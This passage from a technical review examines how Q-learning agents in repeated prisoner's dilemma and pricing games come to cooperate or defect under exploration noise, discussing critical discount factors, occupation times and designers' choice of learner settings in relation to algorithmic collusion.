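Barfuss and Meylahn then measure how often learners reach win-stay, lose-shift with and without sampling noise.

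| Type of learning | Share reaching win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Infinite batches, α = 1 | At most 1.6% of starting strategy pairs |
| Infinite batches, α and ε below 0.1 | At most 40–50% of random starting values |
| Batches of 4,096 or 2,048 rounds, α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 | Over 80% of random starting values |

The 1.6% is four of the 256 strategy pairs, the same number as in Meylahn and Janssen's graph with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. For infinite batches with smaller α, they started learners from 250 random sets of values at each setting, with γ = 0.99. More than half of these sets led to always defect when either α or ε was above about 0.1.

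The finite-batch runs used 1,000 random starts, again with γ = 0.99. Each learner keeps two tables of values. One determines its actions and stays fixed during the batch, while the other collects new estimates. At the end of the batch, the learner moves the first table a fraction α of the way towards the new estimates. Batches contained 4,096 rounds in the game with T = 1.5 and 2,048 in the other game. The share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to over 80% within roughly 100,000 rounds, or a few dozen updates.

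This confirms the claim that noise can double the rate of cooperation, although the noise-free maximum comes from small learning rates and the noisy runs used α = 0.3. Noise-free learners did worse at α = 0.3, so comparing both at that rate would probably show a larger effect.

### Why large batches are still noisy

Even a batch of 4,096 rounds gives a learner little information about rare situations. If defection is the greedy action for both players and ε = 0.1, both cooperate in only about 10 rounds of the batch. Each learner cooperates immediately after such a round about once every two batches.

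A high γ is necessary for the cooperative equilibrium, but it also makes the value estimates noisier. At γ = 0.99, the value of an action depends on payoffs over roughly the next 100 rounds, and the batch contains only about 40 separate stretches of that length.

If a learner never samples an action in some situation during a batch, the algorithm pulls the estimated value of that action towards zero, whereas an ordinary Q-learner would leave it unchanged. During mutual defection, this mostly affects the estimated value of cooperating after mutual cooperation. That estimate should be positive, so the pull lowers it and is unlikely to explain the extra cooperation.

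### Why the noise favours cooperation

Errors could just as well move learners out of cooperation as into it. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is more stable under noise than the other strategies. Their evidence is that its share keeps rising, while the shares of always defect and grim trigger rise at first and then fall. A difference in stability under noise is needed to explain the fall of always defect, but not the fall of grim trigger, which is not an equilibrium at these settings.

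The calculated gap between the two actions' values at each equilibrium supports their suggestion. The learner changes its greedy action only if an error exceeds this gap. For win-stay, lose-shift, the table gives the smallest gap among the four situations, at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

| T and S | Gap under win-stay, lose-shift | Gap under always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and −0.2 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 1.25 and −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

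In both games, dislodging a cooperating learner takes a larger error than dislodging a defecting one. This is only a rough guide, because the errors may differ in size between the two equilibria, and a single changed action does not always move the pair to the other equilibrium.

Barfuss and Meylahn also varied the settings, with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, and measured the outcome after two million rounds. At many settings, nearly all pairs ended in win-stay, lose-shift. Exploration at ε = 0.3 led to little cooperation, and very low exploration slowed learning. A higher α sped up learning but sometimes reduced cooperation.

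Batch size had no consistent effect. This weakens the case that sampling noise is the cause, since larger batches contain less noise and should bring the results closer to the noise-free 40–50%. Even 10,000 rounds may be too few for that, but the simulations do not show whether they are. Barfuss and Meylahn acknowledge that a formal theory of the noise is missing, and they did not test Boltzmann exploration.

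### A cycle in one model, an equilibrium in the other

In Galla's main example, the noise-free system's only stable outcome is a single point, and the players' probabilities respond smoothly to every error. Noise pushes the players off this point, and the rotation of best replies turns the push into an oscillation. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners have two equilibria, and small errors leave their greedy actions unchanged. They can therefore stay at one equilibrium for a long time until a large enough error moves them, and they end up mostly at the one that is harder to leave.

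The number of stable outcomes seems to matter more than the type of learner. When Galla lowered the temperature enough to make always defect stable, small batches moved his players from always defect towards tit-for-tat, much as noise moves memory-one learners out of defection. Noise can also trap players on one choice, as *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) shows for learners with finite batches. The paper also estimates how the time to escape from a region of play depends on batch size.

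Neither model isolates the effect of noise on ordinary Q-learners that update after every round, where sampling errors and stale estimates occur together. Galla partly tested this case by giving less weight to the payoffs of strategies the player had not used. At N = 1, the cycles disappeared only when this weight was below a threshold, and near zero the players could settle on a single strategy. Even at zero, the rule differs from Q-learning because the scores of unused strategies decay instead of staying unchanged.

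Barfuss and Meylahn also simulated learners that update after every round. With T = 1.5, S = −0.2, ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.98, the pairs eventually cooperated almost all the time, but this took around a million rounds, ten times as many as the batch learners needed. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation between two learners in 1996 because their runs were too short and included too little exploration. It is unknown how much of the cooperation in the round-by-round simulations comes from noise, because their settings differ from those of the batch simulations and no noise-free version of them has the same stale estimates.

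## Constant exploration with one-round memory: how much time is spent cooperating

Barfuss and Meylahn's learners ended up mostly at the equilibrium that was harder to leave. Meylahn and Schäfer use this idea to make numerical predictions for ordinary Q-learners with one round of memory, which update after every round and never reduce α or ε. Because exploration keeps disturbing these learners' estimates, the predictions give the share of time they spend on each strategy rather than a final strategy.

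### Occupation time

The occupation time of a strategy pair is the share of rounds in which the two learners' greedy actions match it. If both learners' greedy actions form win-stay, lose-shift in 120 million of 200 million rounds, that pair's occupation time is 60%. An exploratory move does not interrupt the count unless the resulting update changes a greedy action.

Meylahn and Schäfer measure the time spent cooperating rather than the probability of converging on cooperation because the harm from high prices depends on how long they last. Win-stay, lose-shift is the only one of the three equilibria available to memory-one learners that sustains cooperation under exploration. They therefore ask when learners spend more time playing win-stay, lose-shift than always defect.

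### What the theorem covers

Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if the learning rate α is small enough, the learners keep returning to a certain set of strategy pairs, whatever values they start from. The set includes every pair in which each player's strategy is the best response to some strategy. Always defect belongs to this set, as does win-stay, lose-shift whenever it is an equilibrium, so neither lock-in nor collapse is permanent at these learning rates.

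The proof uses the fact that exploration gives every sequence of moves some chance of occurring. For K rounds, a partner may therefore happen to behave exactly as if it followed a given strategy, so the learner faces what looks like a fixed environment. An error bound that Carolyn Beck and R. Srikant published in 2012 shows that the learner then has a positive chance of ranking its actions correctly by the end of those K rounds. This can happen from any starting point, so over an unlimited time it happens infinitely often.

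The proof requires α to be below

α_c = 2D²(1 − γ)² / [D²(1 − γ)² + 4096γ²]

Here D is the smallest difference between the values of the two actions, over all situations and partner strategies, with payoffs scaled so that T = 1 and S = 0 and Q-values multiplied by 1 − γ. If D is 0.1 and γ is 0.8, α must be below about 0.0000003, and K must be more than 100 million rounds. Even if D were 1, its largest possible value, α would have to be below about 0.0003 at γ = 0.55. The learners in the main simulations use an α of at least 0.1, so the theorem does not cover them, although the bound is probably far stricter than necessary. The theorem also gives no useful estimate of how long a return takes.

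Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, again for small enough α, the occupation time of each pair approaches a fixed number that does not depend on the starting values. Repeated returns alone do not guarantee this, because the shares of time could keep drifting. The missing step is to show that the learning process has the strong Feller property, which roughly means that a tiny change in the Q-values never causes an abrupt change in the probabilities of what happens next. Meylahn and Schäfer do not know whether the process has this property, though the conjecture could be true without it.

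### The critical discount factor

A learner leaves an equilibrium when the order of its two Q-values flips, which is most likely to happen in the situation where the gap between them is smallest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore calculate the smallest gap at each equilibrium and predict that the learners spend more time at equilibria where this gap is larger.

Under always defect, the gap is the same in every situation:

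(1 − ε/2)(P − S) + (ε/2)(T − R)

This is what a learner loses by cooperating once with a partner that cooperates only when it explores.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, the gap is smallest after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection, the two situations in which the strategy cooperates:

γ(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)] − [(1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S)]

The last bracket is the immediate gain from defecting. The term before it is the discounted loss in the next round, when both players normally defect. Later rounds do not matter, because two players who follow the strategy are equally likely to choose the same move whether or not they did so in the previous round.

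Setting the two gaps equal and solving for γ gives the critical discount factor:

γ_c = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε) · [2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}

Cooperation should dominate when γ is above this value. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, the gap is 0.105 under always defect and 0.554γ − 0.195 under win-stay, lose-shift, so the two are equal at γ ≈ 0.54. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium from γ ≈ 0.35. Between 0.35 and 0.54, the learners can cooperate in equilibrium, but it takes a smaller error to end cooperation than to end defection. At ε = 0.2, the critical value rises to 0.71. If R is only 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 1.31, which is higher than any discount factor, so cooperation is never predicted to dominate.

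The formula depends on the payoffs only through the ratio (R − P)/(T − S), which compares the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection with the full range of payoffs. In the shared-pool game, this ratio is g − 1.

| (R − P)/(T − S) | Example | γ_c as ε approaches 0 | γ_c at ε = 0.1 | γ_c at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0 | Never | Never | Never |
| 0.6 | Shared pool, g = 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.85 | Never |
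| 0.7 | T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | Shared pool, g = 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

When exploration is rare, the condition reduces to R − P > (T − S)/(1 + γ), so even very patient learners need R − P to be more than half of T − S. With T, R, P and S equal to 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is exactly half, so the condition fails. At ε = 0.1, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for those payoffs when γ exceeds 0.65, but its smallest gap is always narrower than that of always defect.

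The formula fits one of Barfuss and Meylahn's results, which Meylahn and Schäfer did not use to derive it. Barfuss and Meylahn found little cooperation in their two games at ε = 0.3, and γ_c exceeds 1 for both games at that exploration rate. Their learners use a slightly different update rule, but recalculating the gaps for that rule gives the same prediction.

### How long learners take to forget their start

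The learning rate α does not appear in the formula because both gaps are differences between correct Q-values, which do not depend on α. But α determines how far the estimates stray from those values. If observations vary independently around a fixed mean, an estimate's standard deviation is √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single observation. This factor is 0.23 at α = 0.1 and 0.07 at α = 0.01. A gap of three standard deviations at α = 0.1 is therefore nearly ten at α = 0.01, so the order of the Q-values hardly ever flips at the lower rate. A slow learner can thus stay wherever its starting values took it for longer than any simulation lasts, even if theory predicts that it will eventually spend most of its time elsewhere.

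Meylahn and Schäfer measured this effect with runs of 200 million rounds. For each setting they used ten starting points:

- one with every Q-value at the highest payoff and one with every Q-value at the lowest
- three with the correct Q-values for always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift
- five with random Q-values

They compared the share of time the learners spent in each of the five strategy pairs that account for most of the play. If each share differed by less than 5 percentage points between any two starting points, they treated the starting point as no longer affecting the learners.

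The three plotted examples differ in how closely their ten runs agree. In one, all ten runs reach the same occupation times well before the end. In another, the runs remain far apart, so the starting values still determine how much the learners cooperate after 200 million rounds. In the intermediate example, a pair of learners keeps one pair of strategies for a very long stretch, then switches to another for a similarly long stretch, and each switch changes the trend in the running shares of time. The ten runs end fairly close together, but the shares have not settled, and stopping a run during a cooperative stretch would overstate cooperation.

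The test covered values of α and ε from 0.01 to 0.20 and of γ from 0.65 to 0.85, with payoffs chosen so that all three equilibria existed. The border between settings where learners forget their start and settings where they do not is sharp in most of this range. It roughly follows

ε ∝ γ/α

so halving the learning rate means that the learners need about twice as much exploration. Patient learners also need more exploration than impatient ones. At γ = 0.85 the border blurs, and slow switching is common over a wide range of settings.

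### Testing the boundary

For the main test, Meylahn and Schäfer kept to settings where the learners' starting point has little lasting effect. They used values of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for each of α and ε, values of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 for γ, and 380 combinations of R and P with T = 1 and S = 0. They ran each of the resulting 13,680 parameter combinations from the same ten types of starting point for 200 million rounds.

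The five strategy pairs they track are the three equilibria and two others that often appeared in preliminary runs. In one of these two, both players always cooperate. In the other, both use lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection and appears in Bertrand and colleagues' proof. The five pairs together account for 90% of the time on average at α = ε = 0.1, but only 77% at α = ε = 0.2. The other two pairs occur mainly when R is close to T, where defecting against a cooperator gains very little.

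Grim trigger is almost absent, although it is an equilibrium in part of the range. The gap rule can explain this in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the gaps for that game in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. By their formulas, the smallest gap under grim trigger is smaller than the gap under always defect whenever grim trigger is an equilibrium and learners explore. At b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the smallest gap is 0.54 under grim trigger, 1 under always defect and 1.36 under win-stay, lose-shift.

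Meylahn and Schäfer score the boundary by using it to label each parameter combination as cooperative or not, then comparing the labels with the simulations. They measure agreement with the macro F1 score. For each label, the F1 score combines precision, the share of predictions of that label that are correct, with recall, the share of actual cases of that label that are correctly predicted. The macro score averages the two F1 scores. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts defection scores at most 0.5.

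| An outcome counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| Cooperative pairs fill over half of the time spent in the five tracked pairs | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Mutual defection fills less than half of all rounds | About 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation fills at least half of all rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation fills more than half of the share it would have under win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 to 0.9 |

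Meylahn and Schäfer summarise the scores as 0.85 to 0.95, but this range fits only the first two criteria. They also shifted the boundary along R, P and γ, and the score fell as the boundary moved away from the position the formula gives. The match is therefore unlikely to result from a loose criterion.

### Where the boundary fails

Mutual cooperation scores are low because learners that stop defecting in most rounds do not go straight to cooperating in most rounds. One-sided defection is most common near the boundary and on its cooperative side, and the players are exploited about equally often. Exploration also limits mutual cooperation, even under cooperative strategies. At ε = 0.2, two players who always followed win-stay, lose-shift would both cooperate in only 67% of rounds. If they followed it 60% of the time and rarely cooperated together otherwise, they would both cooperate in about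 40% of rounds, and the run would fail the third criterion.

The first criterion is lenient because it counts lose-shift as cooperative, although two players who use it defect together about half the time. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the boundary marks where defection stops dominating but does not precisely predict full mutual cooperation.

Accuracy also falls as γ rises. For fixed γ and ε, the predicted boundary is a straight line in a plot of R against P, but the simulated one is curved, and the difference grows with γ. Meylahn and Schäfer attribute this to runs that are too short for patient learners. They did not test the boundary above γ = 0.85, partly because the variance of Q-value estimates grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, the value used in several of the studies discussed earlier, the variance would be three times as large as at 0.85.

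Slower learning and less exploration have a similar effect. The score by strategy pair is 0.85 at α = ε = 0.05 and 0.82 at α = ε = 0.025. At the lower setting, only 64% of the cases with one of the two labels fall on the correct side of the boundary. The formula does not include starting values, which still matter in many of these runs.

Even where the prediction works, the timescale is long. A program that made one decision a second would need more than six years to play 200 million rounds. For many pairs the starting point stops mattering sooner, but few markets would stay unchanged long enough for the long-run shares to be a good guide. The results also come from two players with lookup tables and two actions each, so they do not show whether the gap rule works for larger groups or neural-network learners.

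### The noise that the gap rule leaves out

How easily learners leave an equilibrium depends on the width of the gap and the size of the random errors around it. Meylahn and Schäfer use only the gap because the exploration rate is the same at every equilibrium. They acknowledge that the errors can still differ, since they also depend on the payoffs.

Geng and colleagues calculate both parts for a simpler case, a memoryless learner that plays against a copy of itself and updates after large batches. Their game is a stag hunt, in which R is higher than T, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without memory. With batches of B rounds, the time needed to leave an equilibrium follows

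log(expected time) ≈ B · G² / (α · σ²)

where G is the gap and σ² measures the noise at that equilibrium. Halving α doubles the logarithm, which roughly squares the time. It does so at both equilibria, so α does not decide which one takes up more time. This agrees with its absence from γ_c and its large effect on how long learners take to forget their start.

The noise can still reverse a prediction that uses only gaps. In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3.2, P = 1 and S = 0, and with exploration close to zero, the gap is 0.8 under cooperation and 1 under defection, so the gap rule favours defection. But most of the noise comes from the rarely played action. A cooperating learner's trials of defection yield 3.2 or 1, while a defecting learner's trials of cooperation yield 4 or 0, a much wider spread. G²/σ² is 0.13 for cooperation and 0.06 for defection, so the learner spends more time cooperating.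 Nobody has worked out these noise terms for memory-one learners in the prisoner's dilemma, where they might explain part of the curve in the simulated boundary.

Geng and colleagues also simulated memory-one learners in the donation game, with b = 5, c = 1, α = 0.1, γ = 0.999 and batches of 64 rounds. The learners began by always defecting and moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula predicts this, since γ_c is about 0.51 at the final exploration rate of 0.01. The result supports the formula only weakly, because exploration started at 1 and fell during the run, and the simulation covers only one point, far inside the cooperative region.

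### Designers who choose their own settings

The boundary describes what happens once α, ε and γ are fixed. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that long spells of cooperation do not by themselves amount to algorithmic collusion, because firms would also need a reason to use such learners. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) studies firms' choice of learner in a pricing game. Two sellers each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 6, and the cheaper one serves the entire market. Each seller's Q-learner sees only its rival's last price.

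Before play begins, each designer picks one of ten values for each of α, ε and γ. Carissimo and colleagues simulated all one million combinations of the two designers' choices, running each combination 40 times for 40,000 rounds. A designer's payoff is its average profit over the whole run, so any profit lost to exploration lowers the payoff.

Carissimo and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose a learning rate α = 0.12, an exploration rate ε = 0.278 and a discount factor γ = 0.22. Prices there are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. In the combinations that are best for the two designers together, one learner has high values of all three parameters, while the other has low values and earns more. The researchers conclude that strongly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings. They call this coordination orchestration and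 regard it as explicit collusion.

At the equilibrium settings, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula predicts mostly defection in a prisoner's dilemma unless R − P is at least 90% of T − S. But designers facing a prisoner's dilemma might choose other settings, and nobody has run the same search with that game and learners that remember both players' moves.

The equilibrium is approximate because the grid is coarse and picking the best of 1,000 settings from averages over 40 runs leaves some room for chance. Carissimo and colleagues argue that a rational designer would not let exploration fade, but their search includes only constant settings, so it does not directly test fading exploration.

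Other work supports the idea that designers have individual incentives to depart from the settings that are best for everyone. In Conjeaud's shared-pool simulations, players tended to explore more than was best for the two together. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) reports that in a route-choice game, a single player gains by exploring more when all players use the jointly best ε of 0.01, and by cutting its own α to about 0.01 when all use the jointly best α of about 0.6. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), where players choose among Q-learning strategies, higher learning rates likewise tended to help the opponent more for some strategies.

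In Compte's simulations, by contrast, each designer gained by giving its own learner a small bias towards cooperation. Whether competing designers end up with cooperative learners therefore depends partly on which settings they can change.
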